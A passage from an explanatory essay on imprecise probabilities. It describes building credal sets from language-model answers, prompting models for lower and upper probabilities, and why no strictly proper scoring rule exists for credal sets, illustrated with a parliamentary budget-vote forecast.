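The overseer can collect many coherent sets of answers and keep them all, instead of interpreting one inconsistent set. She might vary the wording, repeat the same prompt, or use several versions of the model. In each attempt, she asks about all the outcomes and repairs the answers if necessary, which yields one distribution. These distributions and their mixtures form a credal set. The set can't be empty, and an event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any attempt gave it.

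Repeating the same prompt is the least informative way to build a credal set. Suppose the model's answers for passage are normally distributed around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The average gap between the lowest and highest answer is then 0.19 for five runs, 0.30 for twenty and 0.40 for a hundred. The interval keeps widening even though each run teaches her more about the model's average answer. Its width therefore depends on how many times she asks rather than on anything happening in parliament.

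She can avoid this by averaging the runs for each wording and using the smallest and largest averages as the bounds. The remaining width comes mostly from the wording. Averaging also doesn't remove disagreement between models. When Kotawala increased the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, forecasts combined from three models stayed an average distance of 0.143 from coherence on negations.

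Changing the sampling settings can also produce a large but meaningless spread. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) had four models write 100,000 stories under five settings, such as a low or high temperature. They scored how much the stories for each prompt differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, and drew the smallest convex region around the scores. They calculated that the choice of setting accounted for between 39 and 72 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, and they call this part "epistemic", a term for uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

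Raising the temperature doesn't make a model more ignorant, though. These regions contain scores for variety rather than probabilities of events, so the percentages don't carry over to forecasts. But an overseer who mixes answers from different temperatures risks the same mistake of treating variation caused by temperature as ignorance.

### Credal Large Language Models

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) give the most developed version of this approach in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They trained five *adapters* for each of three small open models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves while its original weights stay fixed. Each adapter was trained on its own random resample of the same question-answering data, with its own training settings. The idea is that the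 data doesn't determine which settings are right, so the disagreement between the adapted versions should show what the data leaves open.

Each version gives a probability to every candidate answer. For each answer, the smallest of the five probabilities is the lower probability and the largest is the upper probability. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability is above the upper probability of every rival. Otherwise, it lists all the answers this rule doesn't eliminate.

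In one example, the question was what families make for the festival of Diwali, and the passage supplied with it gave the answer, "special holiday meals". The five versions gave the first word, "special", probabilities from 0.029 to 0.938, an almost vacuous interval, even though their answers differed only in capitalization. Three were more likely to begin with a small letter and two with a capital. For open-ended questions, the system therefore groups answers that mean the same thing before it calculates the bounds. It also raises every upper bound by the total probability of the answers it didn't write out.

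On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions, and 89 to 98 per cent of these answers were correct. Manchingal and colleagues also grouped the questions by confidence and compared each group's interval with its share of correct answers. The share fell inside the interval in 24 of 30 groups. Most misses were in the highest-confidence groups, where the five versions agreed slightly too much.

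Much of the benefit came from having five versions, whether or not the system kept them as a set. On a test of questions about short passages, the researchers let Gemma skip the fifth of the questions it was least sure about. It answered 85.0 per cent of the rest correctly when they ranked the questions by the credal bounds, and 84.5 per cent when they ranked them by the uncertainty of the five versions' average. The original model scored 79.5 per cent. The credal set's advantage over averaging was larger in other cases, including about 8 points for Qwen on the same test, but averaging did better in a few.

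### Does the width measure the evidence?

An obvious objection is that all these sets describe the model and the prompts rather than the evidence. Wording can widen an interval even when the evidence is good, as the capital letters did, and shared training can narrow it despite bad evidence. Manchingal and colleagues accept much of this. They describe disagreement between adapters as "sensitivity to the chosen fits" and warn that errors in the underlying model can survive even if all five versions agree.

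The experiments include a fairer test of the objection, which changes the evidence but keeps the question the same. When an unrelated passage replaced the original, the share of questions on which the system committed fell from 31–48 per cent to 4–8 per cent. Bounds that reflected only wording or training would not have changed so much. So their width can reflect missing evidence, at least for short factual questions whose answers are in a supplied text.

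However, this doesn't show that disagreement between versions is what tracks it. With the wrong passage, each version spread its probability over many answers that the system never wrote out, which raised the upper bounds. The average of the five versions also reacted to the wrong passage. With a threshold chosen to give the same commitment rate on the correct passages, it answered at most 8 per cent of the questions when the passage was wrong.

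The same researchers also gave the systems harmful requests. Gemma's versions committed to an answer on 97 per cent of them, compared with 38 per cent of harmless instructions, and those answers were refusals. The versions agreed because safety training had taught them all to refuse. Refusing was right, but the result shows that a narrow interval can come from shared training.

Scientists who run computer simulations face a similar problem. The philosopher Seamus Bradley describes an example in which Frigg and colleagues simulated a chaotic system with a model whose error at each step was less than one part in a thousand. After about eight steps, all the simulations could end up in the lower half of the range while the system itself was in the upper half. The simulations started from slightly different conditions but shared the same small flaw, so their spread did not reveal it.

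Agreement doesn't prove that the evidence is strong either. All five versions of a model may well give 0.5 for both the tested and the untested coin, and the credal set would then contain only 0.5 in both cases.

Disagreement can also shrink without any new facts. In another of Kotawala's experiments, each model first estimated the probability of one outcome without being shown the alternatives. The models then repeated their estimates, given the full list of outcomes, a reminder that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other models' first answers. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.519 to 0.298. Apart from one another's estimates, the models received no new information about the events, so a set whose width came from these contradictions would have narrowed for the wrong reason.

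The objection therefore refutes the claim that a spread of answers is the imprecision in the evidence, but a wide spread is still a reason to look more closely. The overseer can also vary the prompt in ways that correspond to something she doesn't know about the world. For example, if two equally reliable journalists disagree about the coalition's majority, she can give the model one report at a time and keep the wording of the question the same. If the model gives passage a probability of 0.75 with the first report and 0.35 with the second, the interval from 0.35 to 0.75 reflects a real conflict in the evidence. She should then paraphrase the question and repeat the test. If the two answers barely change, she can tell the minister that the width of the interval comes from the dispute about the coalition.

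## Asking a model for lower and upper probabilities

So far the overseer has built credal sets from single numbers. She can also ask the model directly for a lower and an upper probability, as statisticians have long done with people.

### How to ask people

Walley defined lower and upper probabilities as betting prices, which an interviewer can find by making a series of offers. He offers someone a ticket that pays 1 euro if the budget passes, and asks whether she would buy it for 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and so on. The highest price she accepts is her lower probability. He then asks whether she would sell the same ticket for 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and so on, and the lowest price she accepts is her upper probability. If she stops buying after 0.40 and stops selling after 0.70, her interval is 0.40 to 0.70, give or take the size of the steps. She never has to name a best guess. The method's weakness is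 that someone who dislikes gambling or wants a profit will also leave a gap between her prices.

Comparisons between events avoid the use of money. Suppose she thinks passage in February is at least as likely as no passage, and no passage at least as likely as passage in March. The distributions that fit these two judgements give February a probability from 1/3 to 1, no passage from 0 to 1/2, and March from 0 to 1/3. The interviewer can narrow the set by asking her to compare a bet on the vote with a bet on an urn. If she would rather bet on February than on drawing a red marble from an urn with 45 red marbles in 100, February's lower probability rises to 0.45.

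Panels of experts usually get a more structured interview. One version is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends to conservation researchers. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes how experts study the question, privately give a best estimate and an interval, compare answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and then answer again. For the probability of an event, each expert gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, in that order. The interviewer asks for evidence for a low probability before the lower bound, and for a high probability before the upper bound. Asking for the bounds first is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay close to it.

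### Ranges hidden behind round numbers

Most surveys accept only a single number for a probability. The US Health and Retirement Study has asked people over 50 for such probabilities since 1992, and their answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that people's rounding habits were stable between 2002 and 2014. About half gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale. People may give a round number as shorthand for a precise opinion, or because the survey gives them no other way to express a vague one.

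The same researchers separated the two in the survey's 2016 round. They asked people without dementia for the chance that they would develop it, then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded. Anyone who had rounded could answer again with either a number or a range. The 1,255 usable replies divided as follows:

| Type of opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| Exact number from the start | 35% |
| Rounded at first, then a precise number | 14% |
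| Range, or unsure of the chances | 47% |
| Unclear | 4% |

Only about 6.5 per cent of respondents had given a range before the interviewer invited one. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. Of those who gave a number first and a range later, 31 per cent gave a range that excluded their number. People who began with 50 per cent were no more likely than the rest to have a range in mind, so an answer of 50 per cent is weak evidence of ignorance.

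The survey also tested whether the ranges reflected missing knowledge. 42 per cent of people had imprecise opinions when asked for the chance that they would buy long-term care insurance. The share fell to 25 per cent when they imagined knowing that they would never develop dementia, and to 17 per cent when they imagined knowing that they would. The follow-up questions may have led some people to invent a range, but that wouldn't explain why far fewer people gave one once the main unknown was removed.

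### Four prompts for a language model

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, adapted these ideas to language models. Their model receives a question and a list of candidate answers, which it first has to generate itself if the question is open-ended. They then use one of four prompts:

| Prompt | What the model reports for each answer | Requirement |
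|---|---|---|
| Betting price | The most it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the answer is correct | Prices are non-negative and add up to exactly 1 |
| Interval | The smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible | Lower probabilities add up to at most 1 |
| Several models | One probability from each model, or from each run of one model | Each set of probabilities adds up to at most 1 |
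| Possibility | A plausibility score from 0 to 1, with an extra score for "a different answer" | None, because the scores need not add up to anything |

For the first two prompts, a program checks the requirement and asks again until the reply meets it.

The betting prompt produces precise probabilities because it requires the model's highest buying prices to add up to 1. A highest buying price is a lower probability, and lower probabilities that add up to 1 are compatible with only one distribution. If the model would pay at most 0.6 for a bet on passage and 0.4 for a bet on failure, the probability of passage is at least 0.6 and at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Yang and colleagues chose this prompt to measure how widely the model spreads its probability over the answers, which they call *first-order* uncertainty. An overseer who wants imprecise probabilities would have to drop the requirement and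 ask for selling prices too.

For each answer, the several-models prompt takes the lowest and highest probability from any model or run, so it has the weaknesses of every credal set made from repeated answers.

With possibility scores, the program instead divides every score by the highest, so that the most plausible answer gets 1. An answer's upper probability is its rescaled score, and its lower probability is 1 minus the highest rescaled score among the other answers. Scores of 0.8 for passage and 0.6 for failure become 1 and 0.75, which puts the probability of passage between 0.25 and 1. The method lets a model call an unlisted answer plausible without having to give the listed ones lower scores. But the prompt is a poor choice for forecasts because possibility scores cannot represent an even chance. Heads and tails are equally plausible for the tested coin, so both would get the interval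 from 0 to 1.

### A single score for imprecision

To compare questions, Yang and colleagues reduce all the bounds to one number, the *maximum mean imprecision*. It is the widest interval that any set of answers receives:

imprecision = max over *A* of [upper(*A*) − lower(*A*)],

where *A* can be a single answer or any group of them. Every extra answer doubles the number of groups, so they replace the exact value with a limit that is easy to calculate:

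imprecision ≤ 1 − (sum of all the lower probabilities).

The upper probability of *A* is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers outside *A*, and the lower probability of *A* is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers inside it. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives the formula for the limit.

Suppose a model gives these bounds for the budget:

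| Outcome | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in February | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Passes in March | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Does not pass | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A pair of outcomes has the same width as the outcome it leaves out, so the exact imprecision is 0.20. The lower probabilities add up to 0.70, so the quick formula gives 0.30. If the upper probability of "does not pass" were 0.55, the exact value would rise to 0.30, but the quick formula would still give 0.30 because it doesn't use upper probabilities. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues' program never checks that the upper probabilities add up to at least 1. When there are only a few outcomes, the overseer can calculate the exact value.

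### Varying ambiguity and evidence separately

An interval prompt should produce different intervals for the tested coin and the untested one. Yang and colleagues created a similar contrast with letter puzzles. GPT-5-mini had to infer a hidden rule from examples of transformed words and apply it to a new word. The rule moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet and then put the last letter first, which turns APPLE into RNCCY. They also changed each letter of the output to lower case with probability *p*, but ignored case when grading. Adding examples gives the model more evidence about the rule, while raising *p* adds randomness that more examples can't remove.

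They first gave the model 80 examples and raised *p* from 0 to 0.5. Uncertainty measured by the betting prompt or by a plain request for confidence rose roughly in proportion. The interval and several-models scores hardly changed, and the possibility score changed somewhat. Next they held *p* at 0.25 and increased the number of examples from none to 80. The model's error rate and interval score fell together, but the confidence it reported when asked plainly did not improve to match.

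This is the best support so far for the claim that the width of the interval between a model's lower and upper probabilities can depend on the amount of evidence and not on mere randomness. The result comes from one small model and one rule, with 25 runs per setting.

### Results on question answering

Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three collections of questions, drawing 200 from each and repeating the experiment five times. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions, while MAQA and AmbigQA contain open-ended questions, some with several right answers. The table covers questions with exactly one right answer and shows the chance that a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. A method that assigned uncertainty at random would score 0.5.

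| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini: MMLU-Pro | Gemini: MAQA | Gemini: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Several runs | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Possibility | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Plain confidence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Confidence after listing four answers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
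| Confidence after reasoning | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Sampling with clarified questions | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The interval prompt had the best average rank of the ten methods tested, but its advantage over plain confidence came almost entirely from Gemini, where it gained between 0.04 and 0.05. The two were practically equal for GPT-5. The sampling methods, including Wang and Stengel-Eskin's, did badly, but they used only five samples per question.

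The betting prompt was best at detecting which questions had several right answers. For questions that were both ambiguous and hard, multiplying its score by one of the imprecision scores identified wrong answers better than the other methods did. On AmbigQA, each model's chosen answer matched the one with its highest lower probability more often than the one with its highest upper probability or highest single probability. This suggests the lower bounds are connected to what the model does.

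### What quiz questions can tell us about forecasts

A quiz question has an answer that the model might have known, so the model's uncertainty comes from ignorance or from an ambiguous question. A budget vote remains uncertain even for someone who has read everything. A wide interval on a quiz question should be a warning that the answer is wrong, but a forecast of 0.5 to 0.6 isn't wrong just because the budget fails. The scores from Yang and colleagues, who acknowledge that they worked mainly on question answering, therefore don't transfer to forecasts. The letter puzzles are more relevant because they vary the evidence while leaving some randomness.

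The scores also depend only on the order of the interval widths, so the table above would stay the same if a model halved every width. They therefore don't show whether the intervals are wide enough, and on questions about quantities the intervals are far too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95 per cent intervals for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Between 9 and 44 per cent of the intervals contained the true value, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that 99 per cent intervals contained the true value 65 per cent of the time.

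Hobor and colleagues largely fixed this with *conformal prediction*. On 30 per cent of the questions, they measured how far the true answer was from the model's estimate, as a multiple of the width of the model's stated interval. They then found the multiple needed to cover 95 per cent of cases, and widened the intervals for the remaining questions to extend that many widths on each side of the estimate. If the multiple were 2, an interval of 15 to 21 per cent around an estimate of 18 would become 6 to 30.

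The overseer can't do the same for the budget, because nobody will ever learn the "true" probability of a single vote. Still, a model that is overconfident about the number of smokers may well be overconfident about its own probabilities, so she should be more suspicious of a narrow interval than a wide one.

### Words instead of numbers

Models often answer with words such as "unlikely", which are useful for expressing a vague opinion only if the reader knows what the model means by them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but tended to give higher numbers, so a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may assume a lower risk than the model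 intended. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, who tend to read it as either close to 0 or close to 50. People's numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" added up to 85, and the models' to about 96.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models had average errors above 25 points, the error they would have had by always answering 50.

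Models may also use a word differently from how they define it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected GPT-4o's answers to science questions, each with an expression of confidence, and calculated the number for each expression that best predicted whether the answers were right. "Very likely" came out at 0.355, compared with 0.853 in surveys of people, while "I think" came out at 0.710. "Likely" came out at zero, perhaps because it appeared in only a few answers. These numbers reflect how often GPT-4o was right when it used a phrase, not what it would say the phrase means.

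Both kinds of vagueness differ from the imprecision of a credal set, because "unlikely" covers the same range of meanings whether the evidence is five past budgets or a hundred. The overseer should ask for numbers and, if the minister prefers words, print the numbers beside them.

### A procedure for the overseer

She can combine Walley's prices with the order of questions in the IDEA protocol. A suitable prompt for the budget would be:

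> A ticket pays 1 euro if parliament passes the budget by 31 March. Give the strongest reasons to expect that it will not, then the highest price at which you would buy the ticket. Give the strongest reasons to expect that it will, then the lowest price at which you would sell it. The prices may be equal if the evidence supports a single number, and they may be 0 and 1 if it supports none. Finally, give your best single estimate.

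The prompt contains no sample interval, because the model might copy its width. Asking for prices sets a clearer standard than Yang and colleagues' wording, which uses "plausible" and "defensible." One reader may find a probability of 0.05 plausible and another may not. However, the model has no money at stake, and giving it an incentive to report honest bounds is a separate problem. The overseer should try both wordings. If the widths differ greatly, the intervals reflect the wording more than the evidence.

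As with single probabilities, she should ask about related events in separate conversations while she is testing the model. For the final report she can ask about all the outcomes together. In both cases she checks the bounds, where L and U are the lower and upper probabilities:

| Events | Condition |
|---|---|
| Any event A | 0 ≤ L(A) ≤ U(A) ≤ 1 |
| A and its negation | U(A) + L(not A) = 1 |
| A implies B | L(A) ≤ L(B) and U(A) ≤ U(B) |
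| Rival outcomes, one of which must happen | The L's add up to at most 1 and the U's to at least 1 |
| Each of those rivals | Its U plus the other L's is at most 1, and its L plus the other U's is at least 1 |

Suppose the model gives a bill a 0.45 to 0.65 probability of passing and, in another conversation, a 0.30 to 0.50 probability of failing. The second answer implies a 0.50 to 0.70 probability of passing. The two intervals for passing overlap, so the bounds avoid sure loss, but they are not coherent. Natural extension would keep only the overlap, 0.50 to 0.65, which is right if every bound is reliable. Otherwise 0.45 to 0.70, which covers both answers, is safer, because disagreement between the answers shouldn't narrow the interval.

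Next she tests whether the width means anything, starting with a case where she knows roughly what should happen. She describes a coin of unknown bias, gives its record, and asks for bounds on the next toss. The last column uses Walley's model from earlier, with two imaginary tosses:

| Record | Interval for heads |
|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

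The model's intervals needn't match these, since the limit of two is a choice, but they should narrow from row to row. A model could pass by applying a memorized statistical formula, so she repeats the test with prose about the budget. One version describes five past votes, another a hundred, and a third five votes plus unrelated text that makes the prompt as long as the second. Only the second should produce a clearly narrower interval. She can also use the survey's method and ask the model to suppose the coalition will hold together. If the coalition is the main unknown, the interval should narrow.

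She needs several runs of each version. If widths vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 and she runs each version ten times, the difference between the two average widths has a standard error of about 0.027. A drop of 0.10 would then be convincing, but a drop of 0.03 would not. The added evidence also has to agree with the rest, since conflicting evidence can rightly widen an interval.

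### How elicited intervals go wrong

The simplest failure is a fixed margin around a point guess. If a model always answers with its best estimate plus or minus 0.10, the range adds no information about the evidence. Signs of this failure are ranges of nearly equal width across very different questions and best estimates that always lie exactly in the middle. By contrast, in the dementia survey, only 11 per cent of the people who gave a number and then a range had first given the midpoint of their range.

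Rounding can hide a real change in an interval's width or create a false one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5 per cent. Reasoning models did this less, but 61.1 per cent of their answers were still multiples of 5, about three times the share expected from whole numbers picked at random. If a model rounds both ends of an interval to the nearest 0.05, rounding alone can change the width by up to 0.05. A narrowing from 0.15 to 0.10 may therefore be due to rounding rather than evidence. The overseer should compare versions with very different amounts of evidence, such as five votes and a hundred.

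The width of the interval may also depend on the text's tone. To check, she writes up the same facts twice, once in the style of a confident press release and once with frequent use of "perhaps" and "reportedly", taking care that the hedges don't cast doubt on the facts. If the hedged version widens the interval as much as removing half the evidence does, the width is not a usable measure of evidence. Irrelevant remarks shift single probabilities, so she should test whether they also change the width. Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. The models that Hobor and colleagues tested gave wider intervals when they reasoned for longer, but those intervals didn't contain the truth significantly more often.

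Contradictions between bounds are easiest to detect when the bounds are narrow. If the model gives passage 0.60 to 0.70 and failure 0.50 to 0.60, the bounds incur sure loss. Wide bounds rarely contradict each other, and a model that answered "0 to 1" to every question would pass every check in the table. The overseer should therefore check the average width as well as the number of contradictions, and be wary of a prompt that removes contradictions only by widening every interval.

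## Scoring credal sets so that honesty pays

A model can avoid contradictions by widening all its intervals, and it faces no penalty for this unless someone also scores the intervals against outcomes. The Brier score does this for single probabilities and gives the forecaster a reason to report them honestly. Credal sets have no exact equivalent, and each partial substitute requires something extra from the forecaster, the decision or the data.

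### What one outcome can show

Suppose the model gives the budget a probability of 0.5 to 0.7, and the budget passes. This is consistent with the forecast, but so is failure. One outcome can't show that a forecast of exactly 0.6 was right either. The Brier score works anyway because someone who believes 0.6 has a single expected penalty for each report she could make. Someone whose credal set runs from 0.5 to 0.7 has a range of expected penalties for most reports:

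| Report | Expected penalty if the probability is 0.5 | Expected penalty if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Each member of the set favours its own number, so the score doesn't tell her what to report.

Rewarding intervals that contain the truth doesn't work for a single vote. Hobor and colleagues could check intervals for the number of smokers against a true value, but the only truth available for a vote is the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The rule would therefore always reward the vacuous interval from 0 to 1 and never reward one from 0.5 to 0.7. Measuring the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval doesn't help, because the vacuous interval still gets a perfect score. Rewarding narrow intervals instead favors exact numbers, even when the forecaster has no evidence for them, and "exactly 0.9" scores the same as "exactly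 0.6" because both are equally narrow.

### Why no rule rewards every honest report

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no combination of these rewards can succeed in general. They call a rule *proper* if every member of a forecaster's credal set expects the honest report to score at least as well as any other. The rule is *strictly proper* if at least one member also expects it to score better. No strictly proper rule exists for credal sets. The budget vote shows why, if we assume that single probabilities get the Brier score:

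1. Someone who knows nothing about the vote has the vacuous set. One of its members is certain that the budget will pass, and expects a penalty of zero for reporting 1.
2. That member must not prefer this report to the honest one, "0 to 1". So "0 to 1" must also have a penalty of zero if the budget passes.
3. Another member is certain that the budget will fail, so "0 to 1" must have a penalty of zero in that case too.
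4. The vacuous report therefore always gets a perfect score. Someone who believes exactly 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says so and zero if she claims to know nothing.

Replacing the Brier score with another rule doesn't help. For a forecaster with the vacuous set, the report "0 to 1" must do at least as well as "0.6" in expectation under every probability in the set, including 0.6. For a forecaster whose only probability is 0.6, "0.6" must do better in expectation than "0 to 1". Both comparisons use the same probability and the same penalties, so no rule can meet both requirements. If we only require the rule to be proper, meaning that it never penalizes honesty, it must give the same score to every report that leaves both outcomes possible, and so it never rewards honesty.

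One could object that it is too demanding to require every member's approval. But Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane had already proved in 2012, from different assumptions, that no strictly proper rule can score credal sets with a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalised their theorem, which shows that six assumptions about rational opinion and its accuracy can't all be true:

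| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | Some rational opinions are credal sets |
| Quantifiability | A single number measures how inaccurate an opinion is |
| Extensionality | That number depends only on the opinion and on what happens |
| Continuity | A small change in the opinion changes the number only slightly |
| Admissibility | No rival opinion is more accurate than a rational one whatever happens |
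| Strict immodesty | A rational person expects her own opinion to be more accurate than any other |

For a yes-or-no event, we can see the conflict on a graph. A single probability *q* has a Brier penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the budget passes and *q*² if it doesn't. Plot the first penalty on one axis and the second on the other. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, the points form an unbroken curve. An interval also has one penalty for each outcome, so it is a point on the same graph, and there are only three places it can be:

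| Penalties for the report "0.5 to 0.7" | Position | Comparison with "exactly 0.6" (0.16 and 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.40 | Above the curve | The interval is worse whatever happens |
| 0.16 and 0.36 | On the curve | The two reports always tie |
| 0.10 and 0.30 | Below the curve | The interval is better whatever happens |

The first case makes the interval irrational, and the third makes 0.6 irrational, even for someone who knows that 0.6 is the objective chance. Strict immodesty rules out the remaining case, a tie.

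The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield used a similar argument in 2017 against the view that evidence can require an imprecise opinion. In her example, all we know about a coin is that its chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. If our measure of accuracy treats heads and tails alike, the interval from 0.05 to 0.95 gets the same penalty either way. If that penalty is below 0.25, which is the penalty for 0.5, the interval does better than 0.5 whatever happens. Then 0.5 would be irrational even for a coin known to be fair, which nobody accepts. If the penalty is 0.25 or more, the interval never does better than 0.5. Schoenfield assumes that only accuracy matters and that the measure of accuracy meets some plausible conditions. She concludes that accuracy can't require the interval, and argues that these assumptions make it hard to explain why the interval is even permissible.

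### Are imprecise opinions irrational?

The theorems cause most trouble for Joyce, who holds both that accuracy makes opinions rational and that some rational opinions are imprecise. To keep both views, he would drop the assumption that a single number must measure accuracy. This move has some support, because Seidenfeld and his co-authors found a strictly proper rule that uses more than one number, for forecasters who follow certain cautious decision rules. The rule compares reports on one number first and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.

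Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken strict immodesty instead. On their view, a rational person shouldn't expect another opinion to be more accurate than her own, but she may expect one to be equally accurate. Both 0.6 and the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 can then be rational, but accuracy is no longer a reason for her to choose the interval.

Another reply is to measure how close an opinion comes to the objective chance rather than to the outcome. An interval that covers every chance the evidence allows may then be the best opinion about Schoenfield's coin. This helps less with the budget vote, which has no agreed objective chance. *Scoring rules* rejects the whole approach and argues that accuracy alone can't even show that opinions have to be probabilities.

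The theorems don't show that an interval misdescribes the evidence. If the tested coin and the untested one both get a forecast of 0.5, a score for the next toss can't reflect how much more evidence there is about the tested coin. But the overseer can't promise an adviser that honesty will always earn the best expected score.

### Trading false judgements against missed ones

The philosopher Jason Konek gives up on a neutral rule and looks for reasonable compromises. In *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (2023), he proposes scoring rules that average two types of error. An opinion implies that some bets are worth taking, and it can err by favouring bets that lose or by failing to favour bets that win. The vacuous opinion never makes the first error, but it makes the second as often as possible.

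A simple rule of this kind treats the ends of the interval, *l* and *u*, as someone's highest buying price and lowest selling price for a ticket on the budget passing. If the budget passes, all the sales she would have made lose money, and she has missed every profitable purchase above *l*. Adding up the losses and the missed gains over all prices, and doubling the result, gives a penalty of

*w*(1 − *u*)² + (1 − *w*)(1 − *l*)² if the budget passes, and

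*wl*² + (1 − *w*)*u*² if it does not,

where *w* is the weight on the first type of error. If *l* and *u* are equal, this is the Brier score.

With *w* = 0.6, the report "0.4 to 0.6" has a penalty of 0.24 whatever happens, and "exactly 0.5" has a penalty of 0.25. So someone who knows that a coin is fair should report 0.4 to 0.6, and so should someone who knows nothing about the coin and judges each report by its worst expected penalty. If *w* were 0.8, both would report 0.2 to 0.8.

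The forecaster's attitude to ambiguity also matters. The *Hurwicz criterion* judges an option by a weighted average of its best and worst expected results. Suppose another person is just as ignorant about the coin but gives the best case a weight of 80 per cent. With *w* = 0.6, she would report either 0.73 to 0.86 or 0.14 to 0.27. According to Singh and colleagues, Konek (2019) introduced a family of rules based on this criterion in *IP Scoring Rules* and regards the lack of a rule like the Brier score as an inherent feature of imprecision.

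Such rules can support the philosophical claim that imprecision is sometimes reasonable. They are less useful to an overseer, because two people can report very different intervals from the same evidence, or the same interval from different evidence.

### Scores based on a cautious decision

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a credal set by the loss from the decision it leads to. They assume a cautious user, who works out each action's highest expected loss under any probability in the set and chooses the action for which that loss is lowest. They also assume that the outcomes come from several probabilities, as they would from a coin whose bias keeps changing, and judge the forecaster by the average loss under the worst of them.

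Suppose a ministry faces many budget votes, whose chances of passing vary between 0.5 and 0.6. Its costs in millions of euros are:

| | Budget passes | Budget does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan | 3 | 13 |
| No plan | 0 | 20 |

If the forecast is 0.5 to 0.6, the worst expected cost is 8 million with a plan and 10 million without one, so the ministry makes a plan. If the forecast is exactly 0.65, the expected cost is 6.5 million with a plan and 7 million without one, so the ministry again makes a plan. Both forecasts lead to the same action, so they get the same score.

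But the forecast of 0.65 underestimates the cost of that action. Fröhlich and Williamson compare calibration to insurance. If a forecaster insured the ministry and charged the cost her forecast implies, she should break even in the worst case. She would do so with a premium of 8 million, but at 6.5 million she would lose an average of 1.5 million per vote if the chance of passing stayed at 0.5.

This separation of score and calibration also occurs outside the example. With a single stable probability, the forecast with the best expected score is also calibrated, but Fröhlich and Williamson prove that with several probabilities, the best-scoring forecast may underestimate losses. To be calibrated for every possible decision, the forecaster has to report the whole set of probabilities that the outcomes come from, updated on the information she has. A smaller set will underestimate the loss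 from some decision. A larger set avoids this but may make the user too pessimistic.

Their score is proper in a weak sense. Reporting the correct set never scores worse than reporting anything else, but for every decision problem there is some credal set for which reporting a single probability from inside it scores just as well. However, for any incorrect set there is a decision problem in which the correct set scores better. An adviser whose forecasts serve many people with unknown aims therefore has a reason to report the correct set, even if an adviser to a single ministry does not.

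Fröhlich and Williamson tested these ideas on US survey data by predicting whether people had a job. They fitted a simple model for each of the 50 states and used the 50 models' predictions for each person as the credal set. They compared this with one model fitted to all the data, and with models trained to keep the average loss low in the worst state. The table shows the average loss in the worst state on new data (lower is better) for four ways of weighting the two possible mistakes.

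| Cost of wrongly predicting a job | Cost of wrongly predicting no job | Credal set | One model for all states | Trained for the worst state at these costs |
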